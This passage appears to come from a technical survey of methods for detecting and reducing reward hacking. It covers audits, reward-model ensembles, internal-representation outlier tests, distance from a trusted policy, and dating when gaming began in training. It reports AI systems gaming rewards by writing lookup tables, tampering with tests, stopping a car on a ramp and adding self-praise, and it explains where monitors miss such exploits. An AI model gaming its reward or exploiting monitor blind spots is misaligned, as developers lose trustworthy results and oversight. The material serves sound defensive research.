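- *Assumptions about the reward or how models exploit it.* Moya and colleagues point to an analysis of gradient penalties which assumes, among other things, that small changes in an action cannot change the true reward abruptly. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less reasoning than solving the task. Its method, TRACE, cuts the model's reasoning short at different points and measures how early the model can already earn the reward. Early success counts as a sign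 of gaming. In mathematics, this improved detection by over 65% compared with the strongest monitor that read the reasoning, but the assumption would fail for an exploit that takes more work than the task.
- *A trusted policy.* If people know that another model rarely hacks, staying close to it limits hacking. Moya and colleagues show that the two models' probabilities of hacking differ by at most √(K/2), where K is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. With K = 0.02 and a trusted model that hacks 1% of the time, the other model hacks at most 11% of the time.
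- *Labelled examples.* A detector can learn from cases that people have already marked as gaming, but the lesson may not transfer. In *RH-Detect* (2026), training a language model to detect gaming raised its average AUROC across several collections of examples and lowered it on one called School of Reward Hacks. A choice of words can sometimes replace labels. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, read uncertainty from a model's internal state using directions built from words for doubt and certainty, and report preliminary evidence that the same method can detect gaming with different words.
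- *A second model's knowledge.* Another model may know what the task requires, as the language model in *When to ASK* might know about coins.
- *Audits.* Somebody checks a sample of accepted responses against the intended task.

### Correcting training with audits

An audit provides the true value of c for a particular response, which the training record lacks. In the example above, an auditor who knows what the developer wants can distinguish the Larger world from the other two by checking only answer B on the pair (7, 2).

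Moya and colleagues use audits to change how the model learns. Each audited hack indicates how to adjust the parameters to make that hack less likely. The adjustment can also make correct answers less likely, because they depend on the same parameters, and in one of their simulations both initially became rarer. To prevent this, they remove the part of the adjustment that would affect the overall acceptance rate. If g is the gradient of the verifier's reward and h is the gradient of the probability of audited hacks, the correction is

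u = −λ [h − g (g·h)/(g·g)],

where λ sets its strength. The subtraction makes u perpendicular to g, so for very small steps the acceptance rate keeps growing as fast as it would without the correction. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks. If the acceptance rate rises and hacks become rarer, correct answers must therefore become more common.

On the digit-replacement task, ordinary training left only 2.2% of answers correct. The correction raised this to 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited, and to 95.2% when a random quarter of them were. The result is encouraging, but the model was small, the hack was always the same, and every audit was accurate. In the simulations, hacking stayed common when the audits covered too few of the hacks.

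The same audits can serve as a monitor. After ordinary training on the digit task, about 98% of accepted answers were hacks, so checking one at random would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Rare hacks take many more audits to find. If 1% of accepted answers are hacks, 100 random audits have a 63% chance of including at least one, and raising that to 95% takes about 300. This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every hack, and hacks are harder to recognise in a large program than in a string of digits.

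## Uncertainty about the reward itself

Audits add information about the intended task one response at a time. A system can also hold several hypotheses about what people want and treat disagreement among them as a warning.

Uncertainty about an answer differs from uncertainty about what counts as a good answer. Only the second kind is directly relevant to unintended objectives, because a model that games its reward can be correctly confident about its score, as in the lookup table example.

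Suppose the coding agent considers its reward equally likely to be the pass rate on the visible tests or the pass rate on the hidden tests. Its two programs then compare as follows.

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.480 | 0.43 |
| Lookup table | 0.97 | 0 | 0.485 | 0 |

An agent that maximised the average would still choose the table by a tiny margin, while one that compared worst cases would submit the genuine compiler. Doubt about the reward therefore changes what the agent does only if the agent is also cautious, and the agent needs a source for the alternative reward.

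### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to derive alternative rewards from the one a designer wrote down. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer has only dirt and grass in mind, and the robot behaves well on maps with only those terrains. Later it meets lava, which the reward does not mention. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive straight into the lava.

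The method treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, not as the definition of it. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. A reward that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour on Alice's maps as the one she wrote, so the robot should consider both plausible.

In the formal version, each path ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of dirt, grass and lava cells it crosses, and its reward is the weighted sum w·φ(ξ). Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, and let φ̃ be the average features of the paths a robot would take on the training maps if it followed w̃. If the true weights are w, the probability that Alice writes w̃ is proportional to exp(β w·φ̃), where a larger β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule gives

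P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the robot's belief before it sees Alice's reward. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written, each with the features of the paths it would lead to.

The training maps contain no lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w), and the lava weight has no effect on the calculation. The robot learns about dirt and grass, but its belief about lava does not change if its initial beliefs about the terrains were independent.

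To act on these beliefs, the robot samples several plausible sets of weights and chooses the path with the best worst-case reward across them. Suppose the target is worth 10, each dirt cell is worth −1, and the sampled weights for lava are −10, 0 and 5. A short route across three dirt cells and one lava cell is then worth −3, 7 or 12, while a long route across eight dirt cells is always worth 2. A literal robot that gives lava a weight of zero takes the short route, and so does a robot that maximises the average, which is 5.3 for that route. The robot that plans for the worst case takes the long route around the lava, because 2 is better than −3.

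*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes another form of caution, in which policies prefer states whose reward varies little across the sampled weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in tests that choosing the worst-case weights separately at each step was more robust than choosing one worst-case set for the whole path.

The same inference can prevent a simple form of gaming. In another version of the grid world, the robot had two sensors that both identified the terrain correctly in training. On the test maps, one sensor classified some cells as the target while the other classified them as grass. A literal robot that relied on the wrong sensor drove to those cells. The cautious robot went to a cell that both sensors classified as the target, because a reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training.

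In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. The cautious robot still entered lava less often than the literal one. Both did worse when the designer's reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could easily mistake a lava cell for the target.

The method has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, which is hard outside small grid worlds. It also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, points out that the true reward may not be one the designer could have written.

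A more serious limit for gaming is that the inference helps only if the loophole is absent from the environment the designer had in mind. Suppose lookup tables already earned full marks in the coding agent's training tasks. Then φ̃ describes lookup tables, and the formula assigns higher probability to rewards that favour them. The inference assumes that designers roughly foresee what their rewards will lead to, which is false when a designer has overlooked an exploit.

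### Scoring answers with several reward models

Developers of language models often learn a reward from people's judgements instead of writing one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. The usual assumption is that

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)])),

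where r is the reward model's score. If one response scores 2 points more than another, the model predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time.

The reward model is a proxy, and the language model can learn to produce responses that it overrates. One defence is to train several reward models from different random seeds and lower the score of any response on which they disagree:

penalised score = mean − k × standard deviation.

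The table applies this to two invented answers, with five reward models and k = 1.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6, 6, 7, 6, 5 | 6 | 0.63 | 5.37 |
| Gamed | 10, 9, 9, 3, 4 | 7 | 2.90 | 4.10 |

The gamed answer has the highest plain mean, but the penalised score ranks the honest answer first because two of the five models lack the flaw that the gamed answer exploits.

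This comparison requires the models to use the same scale. Human preferences determine only the differences between scores, so one model could add 5 to every score for a prompt without changing any predicted preference. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023).

Researchers have used several rules for combining scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three follow from one formula:

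r̃ = −β log ( [exp(−r₁/β) + … + exp(−r_K/β)] / K ).

The formula gives the lowest value an adversary can reach by shifting weight towards the models with the lowest scores, when a penalty for departing from equal weights is added to the weighted average score. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adversary's weights and equal weights. When β is very large, the weights stay nearly equal and r̃ is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, r̃ is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

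For the gamed answer with β = 1, the full formula gives 4.3. The variance rule gives 7 − 8.4/2 = 2.8, which is lower than any of the five scores. Hahami and colleagues note that the variance rule can be too pessimistic in this way, but they still recommend it as the default for small ensembles because a handful of scores gives little information about the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%, so an alarm triggered by high variance among five scores would be noisy.

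### What ensembles gained

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles using a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human raters. This model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the labels. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

They then generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and selected the one that the small models scored highest. Selecting from this many responses with a single small model can lower the simulated human's score for the result, even as the small model's own score keeps rising. Ensembles improved the final result over single models by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with flipped ones. With the lowest-score and variance rules, the result did not get worse at high numbers of responses, but with the plain mean it did when labels were noisy.

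The decline was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which significantly reduced performance.

Training and running several reward models takes a lot of compute, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) uses an uncertainty estimate that developers can add to a single trained model. *RewardUQ* (2026) systematically compared common designs and found that the reward model's size and the model it was trained from mattered most. Much of the earlier work started from generic language models and would probably have done better with models already tuned to score responses.

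### Flaws that every model shares

Suppose another gamed answer scores 9, 9, 10, 9 and 8. Its mean is 9 and its standard deviation is 0.63, the same as the honest answer's. Its penalised score is 8.37, well above the honest answer's 5.37, and a monitor for disagreement does not flag it.

Eisenstein and colleagues found cases like this with real human preferences. They pretrained a language model five times from different random seeds and made five reward models from each version, for 25 per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

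Drawing an ensemble's members from different pretraining runs helped on a summarisation task. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original language model's 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for one whose members came from different runs. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the smaller reward models' errors.

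Reinforcement learning nevertheless found features that all members of the ensemble overvalued:

- A model trained to be helpful wrote roughly half its answers as lists. In the preference data, lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers.
- A model trained on summary quality doubled the length of its summaries and copied much longer passages from the source.
- A model trained on factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which reduces the risk of getting one wrong.

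A list can be a good answer, so these figures measure a change in behaviour more directly than a loss of quality. However, a separate language model that had not seen the preference data also rated responses as worse as training moved further from the original model.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of reward models estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from their training data. Reinforcement learning can push a model toward unfamiliar responses that all the reward models misjudge in the same way.

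Simple algebra shows why more members do not help. Write model i's score as

r_i = r* + b + e_i,

where r* is the true value, b is an error that all the models share, and e_i is an error particular to model i. The standard deviation of the scores depends only on the e_i. Averaging more models makes the e_i cancel out but leaves b untouched. If the shared exploit is really worth 2, then b is 7, and nothing in the five scores reveals it.

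*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for training. It considers a language model trained optimally on the average of n reward models drawn independently from one source, such as repeated training runs. As n grows, the language model's true performance approaches that of a model trained on the source's overall average, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If that overall average is biased, the language model will be biased too, and reward models fine-tuned from the same base are likely to have such a bias.

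Their analysis also shows how strongly training amplifies an error. Optimal training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/λ), where r is the response's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. When λ = 1, overrating a response by 2 points raises its probability relative to accurately scored responses by a factor of about 7. When λ = 0.5, the factor is about 55.

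*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly treats reward hacking as a problem of deciding with a misspecified model, separate from the problem of estimating a reward from noisy comparisons. An ensemble mostly measures the noise in those comparisons. *RewardUQ* provides a way to count the ensemble's failures on labelled pairs. It classes a prediction as confident if the score ranges of the two responses do not overlap. With ranges of one standard deviation on each side, the honest answer scores 5.4 to 6.6 and the shared exploit scores 8.4 to 9.6, so the ensemble's preference for the exploit counts as confident even though it is wrong.

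### Outliers inside the reward model

A gamed response may get an ordinary-looking set of scores but still produce an unusual internal representation in the network that computes them. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced a reward model whose internal representation can be used to detect gaming, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) developed this into a statistical test.

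InfoRM passes each response through a compact representation S. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y),

where X is the input, Y is people's preference, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term favours representations that predict preferences. The second penalises any further information about the input, such as incidental details of style.

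The test has four steps:

1. Record the representations of responses from the language model before reinforcement learning, and of responses it gives during reinforcement learning.
2. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of each later response from the earlier ones.
3. Convert the distance into a p-value, assuming that the original representations roughly follow a normal distribution.
4. Report the share of responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01. Miao and colleagues call this share the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP).

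With a representation of two numbers, a squared distance of 16 has a p-value of exp(−8), or about 0.0003. If training had changed nothing, the MOP would be about 1%.

Miao and colleagues tested the idea with four language models and 15 datasets. The responses that GPT-4 labeled as gamed lay much further from the original responses than the others did. With a standard reward model, the MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as outliers appeared, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. The evidence is mainly plots of distances and of the MOP over time, which show a clear separation but do not give a miss rate at a fixed threshold.

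The detector depends on both the representation and the choice of distance. In an ordinary reward model, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably indicate gaming. In a comparison on one model and dataset, neither ordinary distance nor the angle between representations clearly separated gamed responses.

The labels limit what these results can establish, because GPT-4 looked for excessive caution, irrelevant answers, and wordy or repetitive text, which are all fairly conspicuous. The test also compares responses with the model's own earlier behaviour, so it would miss any gaming that was already common before reinforcement learning. A real improvement could count as an outlier too, although in these experiments the responses that GPT-4 considered normal stayed close to the original ones.

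The distance can also serve as a penalty during training. On harmlessness prompts, with Llama 2 7B as the language model, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's responses to those of a model trained with a variance-penalised ensemble in 56.5% of comparisons and judged them worse in 10.8%. However, training with this penalty rewards the language model for finding exploits that the detector does not flag.

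Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared several defences on programming tasks where a model could tamper with tests or store their answers. Their own method trains a classifier on the reward model's internal activations and reduces the reward for responses it flags. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Gaming rate | Success on held-out tests |
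|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| One reward model | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Mean of several reward models | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| InfoRM | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Classifier on activations | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The gaming rates, measured with GPT-4, show how often the trained language models gamed, not how often the detectors missed gaming. All the defences helped, but even with the best one, gaming was almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning. The ensemble used the plain mean, so the comparison does not test a penalty for disagreement. Beigi and colleagues also tested a method that uses disagreement between reward models to find flawed responses and retrain on them. The gaming rate with this method was 36.4%, and they attribute its weakness to biases that the reward models all picked up from their training data.

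### When honest work causes disagreement

Reward models can disagree about an honest response because the problem is hard or because the solution is new. If an inventive program scored 10, 9, 9, 3 and 4, it would get the same penalised score as the first gamed answer and rank below a routine one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their grid world, which avoids unfamiliar lava, would also avoid "a giant pot of gold".

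Researchers use the same uncertainty in opposite ways. *RewardUQ* lists studies that subtract it from the reward or discard uncertain examples, and others that add it as a bonus to encourage exploration. In the formula of Hahami and colleagues, replacing β with −β turns the penalty into a bonus. Disagreement alone therefore cannot determine whether a response deserves less reward. A penalty reflects the judgement that overrating a bad response is worse than underrating a good one. That judgement is often reasonable when bad responses can do serious harm, but over a long training run the penalty could steer a model away from unusual solutions that people would have liked.

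One reply is to separate the causes of uncertainty. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity in people's preferences from limits in what the reward model has learned. More comparisons might help if its training data included few similar responses, but they will not settle the matter if people are evenly split. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead reduces the reward for both kinds of uncertainty, on the grounds that either makes the reward less trustworthy. This is cautious, but it also reduces the reward for difficult honest work, which can involve both.

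A better response to uncertainty is to get a second opinion, so that an inventive program isn't penalized automatically. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send uncertain pairs of responses to a stronger and more expensive language model and let the reward model score the rest. On reward-model benchmarks, this worked significantly better than sending the same number of pairs at random. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly proposes that an AI judge seek further guidance when it is unsure, and that its uncertainty be calibrated against the most reliable oversight available.

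Consulting the stronger judge only when the reward models' scores disagree misses flaws that the models share. The exploit that scored 9, 9, 10, 9 and 8 would never reach the judge, because those scores agree. Catching it requires checks that do not depend on disagreement, such as the random audits of accepted answers that Moya and colleagues used.

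## Distance from the behaviour of a trusted policy

A monitor can also detect anomalies by comparing a new policy with a trusted one, which it can query in any situation. It runs the new policy, measures at each step how differently the two would act, and counts large differences as anomalies. This method does not depend on disagreement between reward models. Because it compares the new policy with approved behaviour instead of training data, the score carries some information about what people want.

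### The difference at one step

Let P(a) and Q(a) be the probabilities that the trusted policy and the new policy give to action a in the same situation, and let M be their average, (P + Q)/2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL(P‖M) = Σ_a P(a) log [P(a)/M(a)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The squared Hellinger distance is

H²(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a (√P(a) − √Q(a))².

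Suppose a car on a motorway ramp can either move into a gap or wait. The trusted policy moves with probability 90% and the new one with probability 20%, so their average, M, is 55% for moving and 45% for waiting. The two Kullback–Leibler terms are 0.293 and 0.258, and half their sum gives a JSD of 0.28, out of a maximum of log 2, or 0.69. The squared Hellinger distance is 1 − (√0.18 + √0.08) = 0.29, out of a maximum of 1.

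The monitor then has to combine many such distances into one score, and the method it uses can change which policy scores higher. Suppose one policy differs from the trusted one by 0.3 at each of ten steps, while another differs by 0.05 at nine steps and by 0.85 at the tenth. The first has the higher mean (0.30 against 0.13), but the second has the higher range, which is the largest distance minus the smallest (0.80 against 0).

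### The Polynomaly benchmark

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, were the first to directly test such distances as detectors of gaming. They trained agents in four simulators on nine flawed proxies and varied the size of the agents' networks by two to four orders of magnitude. With five of the proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. With four of those five, the drop was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

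The clearest case is a traffic simulator in which cars merge from a ramp onto a motorway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the other cars slightly, while larger networks stop the car on the ramp and never merge. Stopping can raise the average speed because the other cars drive faster. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp. If the car merges, all 20 average 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 can drive at 24, which raises the average to 22.8 even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

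In the epidemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing rules each day. It sees test results but not true infection numbers. The proxy covers public health and the economy but not political damage. Agents with larger networks impose restrictions much earlier, before intensive care units fill up. This keeps both illness and average restrictions low, but it is politically damaging because the public sees strict rules and few signs of disease.

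A developer who tests small models and extrapolates can miss a phase transition, since behaviour looks fine until the threshold. Checking that the proxy tracks the true reward also gives little warning, because the two were positively correlated in most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, even where gaming occurred.

They therefore built Polynomaly, a benchmark in which a detector receives a trusted policy and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. The trusted policy is a small or medium-sized network, because networks of those sizes earned reasonable true reward without gaming. One of the researchers labelled the other policies by their true reward and left out ambiguous ones. The detectors compared actions at every tenth step of five 270-step runs in the traffic simulation, and at every step of 32 runs of 200 steps in the epidemic simulation.

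The five subtasks differ in road layout and in what is wrong with the proxy. The last three columns give the AUROC of each detector.

| Subtask | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, goals wrongly weighted | 10 | 7 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 | 9 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
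| Merge, speed in place of commute time | 23 | 7 | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 12 | 9 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 | 6 | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Every detector fell below 0.6 on at least one subtask, and the best detector varied by subtask. The means did better on three traffic subtasks and the range did better on the other two, so a developer would need to know the flaw in the proxy to pick the right detector.

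The samples are also small. The first subtask has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so reordering a single pair changes the AUROC by almost 0.05. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) at any threshold. On the first subtask, all three detectors reach 0.824, the same score a monitor would get by flagging all ten policies. The range detector does better on the epidemic task, where its best F1 of 0.923 corresponds to catching all six problematic policies with one false alarm among the seven acceptable ones, though finding that threshold required knowing which policies were problematic.

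Later benchmarks evaluate other detectors instead. In *RH-Detect*, the best language models asked to identify gaming reach an AUROC of 0.96, but they have general knowledge of tasks that a distance formula lacks.

### Better and worse policies both depart

The distance between a new policy and a trusted one is zero when the two behave identically, and it grows whether the new policy gets better or worse. Developers train new policies to improve on the trusted one, so genuine improvement is the normal case and a monitor must not flag it.

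*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows the problem in a two-state environment that fits the car on the ramp. The car earns nothing until it merges and one point per step afterwards, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. Suppose the trusted policy merges with a probability of 10% at each step, which earns it 91% of the maximum reward. A policy that merges at once earns 99%, and its squared Hellinger distance from the trusted policy on the ramp is 0.68. A policy that merges with a probability of 0.1% at each step earns only 9%, but its distance is 0.04.

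Averaging the divergence over the whole journey ranks these two policies correctly, because the prompt car spends only one step on the ramp. But both averages are below 0.04, so the threshold would have to be very low. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in other environments a policy with an arbitrarily small average divergence can lose almost all the true reward, while every optimal policy has an arbitrarily large average divergence.

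Polynomaly's third subtask, in which speed replaces commute time, tests this on simulated traffic. Pairing each of its 16 acceptable policies with each of its seven problematic ones gives 112 pairs, and the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence ordered 59 of them correctly, barely more than half. This is a little surprising, because a trusted policy would presumably try to leave the ramp at nearly every step, while the new policy keeps the car parked.

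One possible explanation is that the detectors compare the policies in the situations that the *new* policy reaches. People approved the trusted policy based on how it drives in normal traffic, and nobody checked what it does after a long time parked on a ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that a safe policy may no longer be a meaningful standard in such unfamiliar states. The trusted network in this subtask also had only one hidden layer of four units, so acceptable policies could differ from it considerably.

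### Comparing the states a policy visits

The parked car makes nearly the same choice as the trusted one at any given moment but ends up in a different place. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy is in each state and takes each action there:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ_t γᵗ · 1(s_t = s and a_t = a)].

Here γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in the ramp example, and the bracketed term is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. When the reward depends only on the state, as it does for the car, the monitor can compare states alone. The difference between two policies is then the sum of |μ_π(s) − μ_trusted(s)| over all states, which is at most 2.

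| Policy | Chance of merging at each step | True reward | Difference in actions on the ramp | Difference in states visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 10% | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt | 100% | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Parked | 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 1.64 |

The last column now has the two policies in the right order. There is also a guarantee behind it. If J(π) is a policy's discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then

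|J(π) − J(π_trusted)| ≤ Σ_{s,a} |μ_π(s, a) − μ_trusted(s, a)|.

If a policy stays within 0.1 of the trusted one, it cannot lose more than 0.1 of true reward under any reward function with values between 0 and 1, including one that nobody has managed to write down. The same bound limits any gain to 0.1. A large distance does not show that a policy is worse, since it may visit new states because they are better. The measure is therefore much more useful for ruling out a large loss of true reward than for detecting one.

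Realistic simulators have too many states to count, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the new policy's states and actions from the trusted policy's. The discriminator's average score approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two occupancy measures. They split each training run into ten segments and labelled a segment as gaming if the agent had a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the trusted policy. The table gives the AUROC for detecting these segments.

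| Environment | States and actions visited | Actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato garden | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Blood glucose | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Epidemic | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The tomato garden is a small grid where a robot should water plants but can instead stand at a sprinkler, from which every plant looks watered. In a version of this grid, the gaming policy's actions were closer to the trusted policy's than the desired policy's actions were. But the desired policy was closer in the states it visited, because it and the trusted policy both spent most of their time watering.

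These scores are far higher than those on Polynomaly, even for actions alone, but the test was probably easier. Many of the runs penalised departures from the trusted policy, which kept their honest policies close to it. The hardest task for a monitor is to avoid flagging an honest policy that has been free to improve.

An agent's distance from a trusted policy does not depend on which reward is the true one. In the blood glucose simulator, an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. Laidlaw and colleagues treated the patient's health as the true reward and the cost of treatment as the proxy. Pan and colleagues treated cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, on the grounds that a poorer patient may prefer the cheapest plan. An agent that spends more on insulin to protect health could therefore be gaming in Pan's study and doing its job in Laidlaw's, though its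 distance from any given trusted policy is the same in both.

Training with a penalty on the difference in states visited, at the best penalty strength, produced policies that beat the trusted one in all four environments. A penalty on actions brought no significant improvement in the glucose and epidemic simulators. Designers who cannot see the true reward need another way to choose the strength, and Laidlaw and colleagues suggest the value at which the distance drops most sharply. In traffic, the action penalty set by this rule gave a true reward of about −55,000, close to the −57,000 with no penalty, while a penalty on states and actions visited gave −1,250. The published version, *Correlated Proxies* (2025), reports that this type of penalty also reduces gaming better in RLHF.

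When no trusted policy is available but a gaming policy is, Laidlaw and colleagues reward the policy being trained for its distance from the gaming policy. This prevented gaming in all four environments when they measured distance by the states visited. Measuring it by actions failed in the tomato garden and in traffic, but earned more true reward than the state-based version in the other two environments.

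### Stress-testing the evaluator

A monitor can also test, without using the trusted policy, whether a rise in score depends on features that should not affect it. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, call this an evaluator stress test. Suppose a judge gives an answer 9 points as a bulleted list and 6 as plain paragraphs with the same content. The format accounts for three points, so a model whose scores rose by three during training may have learned only to write lists. Unlike a measure of distance from the trusted policy, this test can distinguish improvement from exploitation, because someone has specified which changes do not affect quality. It will miss an exploit if none of those changes affects the score the exploit earns.

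The evidence for how well this works is hard to interpret. For reinforcement learning, the reported precision is 78.4%, so about one alarm in five was false, and the reported recall is 81.7%. These figures came from 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. The first version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), reported exactly the same figures for a different method, a combination of six detectors. At least two of the six compared the proxy with the true reward, which a monitor in deployment would not have.

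One of those six detectors does measure distance from normal behaviour. It learns how likely each action is given the two before it, then computes an episode's perplexity:

PPL = 2^(−(1/N) Σ_i log₂ P(a_i | a_{i−2}, a_{i−1})).

A perplexity of 4 means that the actions were as surprising, on average, as a choice among four equally likely options. The detector flags episodes whose perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the mean for normal behaviour. It needs only recordings of normal behaviour, not a policy it can query. It has the same ambiguity, though, because a skilful new strategy is also surprising.

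### Dating the onset of gaming

A model changes gradually during training, so a developer may want to know when gaming began as well as whether it happened. The model's earlier versions can then serve as the trusted policy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied this for training in which a language model judges each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

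To know the right date, the researchers planted the flaw themselves. One judge scored the answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a reassuring tone, a fixed three-part format or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two datasets, one on instruction following and one on health. Six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset led to gaming.

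They defined the onset as the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature exceeded their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common onset step and reported the earliest and latest as an interval.

The detectors had access to the prompts, answers and rubrics, but not to which part of a score was the bonus. The best detector was a language-model agent that compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut, measured it with its own programs and narrowed down the date. The simplest detector was a fixed monitor that read three answers, with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately.

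| Run | Reference onset (interval) | Agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |
| Health, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |

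The fixed monitor missed all three health runs. A polite closing phrase looks harmless in any single answer and becomes suspicious only when it spreads through all of them. When also given the scores, the monitor still missed three runs and dated the others less accurately. The agent missed no runs, and its dates were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where the habit grew so slowly that the reference interval spans 142 steps. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs found gaming in every run but sometimes dated it badly, in one case about 300 steps too early. The comparison covers only runs with gaming, so it gives no false-alarm rate for honest runs.

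Exploitation began earlier when the planted feature more often accompanied good answers. Wang and colleagues divided the odds of the feature in successful answers by its odds in unsuccessful ones over the first 60 steps. In the health runs, this ratio was 1.02 for tone, which the model exploited from step 68, and 0.57 for self-praise, which it exploited from step 460. The order was the same in the instruction runs. This is a problem for distance measures, because the earliest exploits start out mixed with real improvement.

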